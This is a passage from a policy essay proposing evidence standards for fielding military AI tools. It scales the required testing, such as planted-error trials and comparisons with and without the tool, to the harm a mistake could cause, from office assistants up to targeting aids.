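| Office assistant for routine documents | Wasted work or a misleading document | Usually | Hours or days |
| Planning tool | A failed mission and avoidable deaths | Until the operation begins | Minutes or hours |
| Targeting aid | Deaths of civilians or friendly troops | No | Seconds or minutes |

Under such a rule, the severity of a possible mistake would set the starting level of evidence required, and the level would rise if the mistake would be hard to reverse or check. The level would apply to each use of a product rather than to the product as a whole. Using an assistant to summarise a safety report would require more evidence than using it to draft a letter, because the summary could hide a lethal hazard.

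Officials could release an office assistant for routine documents after a security review and a quick check of its answers on typical tasks. A few dozen staff could try it for a day, mainly to reveal common misunderstandings that an on-screen notice could correct. Researchers could then give it to some offices a few weeks before others and compare their work. The 30-day target for new models is reasonable here because a longer study would delay a useful tool to prevent mistakes that staff can usually correct.

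Planners would need to try an AI planning tool before anyone relied on it in an operation. Testers could give staff similar problems to solve with and without the tool, with half the groups using it first. They would plant errors, such as a plan that uses infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather, and ask planners what options the software might have left out. Before using the tool in operations, a headquarters should have evidence that plans made with it are at least as good as plans made without it, and that staff catch most of the serious planted errors in the time they would have in a real operation. It could collect much of this evidence by running the tool alongside its normal planning in an exercise. If a tool's plans went into effect within minutes, the headquarters would need the same evidence as for a targeting aid.

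**Targeting aid.** This is where early study matters most. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, as Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports. An approval is worth little if the person has no time or knowledge to refuse. Before using such an aid in combat, a unit should have evidence that:

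- ordinary crews identify targets at least as accurately with the aid as without it, at wartime speed and in each type of terrain where they will use it;
- they reject nearly all the civilian and friendly vehicles that testers plant among the targets;
- they can say what the aid doesn't recognise;
- the commander has seen the results and knows where the unit may not use the aid;
- someone outside the programme has reviewed the test plan and the results.

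Maven shows why the comparison has to include the crew. In a 2024 evaluation by the 18th Airborne Corps, it identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Kane and Chaudhry. AI has improved enormously since then. But even at 60%, Maven might have been very useful for showing analysts where to look, as long as they identified the objects themselves. It would have been dangerous if tired analysts had accepted its labels. The two scores can't show which would have happened.

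Even a good test would leave some risk. If 30 operators each saw ten planted civilian vehicles and accepted none as targets, the true rate of such mistakes would probably be below about 1%. That estimate is somewhat optimistic, because ten answers from one person aren't independent. At a rate of 1%, a unit that saw 1,000 civilian vehicles a week would wrongly accept about ten. The test could rule out a bad aid, but the unit would need further checks before each attack and careful monitoring afterwards.

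The hardest case is a defensive system in a war that has already begun. Its crew may have only seconds to check an alarm, which is a reason to gather more evidence beforehand, but each week of delay for testing may also lead to more deaths. A sensible exception would let a commander field the system early for a narrower use, such as engaging missiles only in areas where no friendly aircraft fly. Testers could study other crews in the meantime, and the permission would expire on a fixed date unless the test results supported renewing it.
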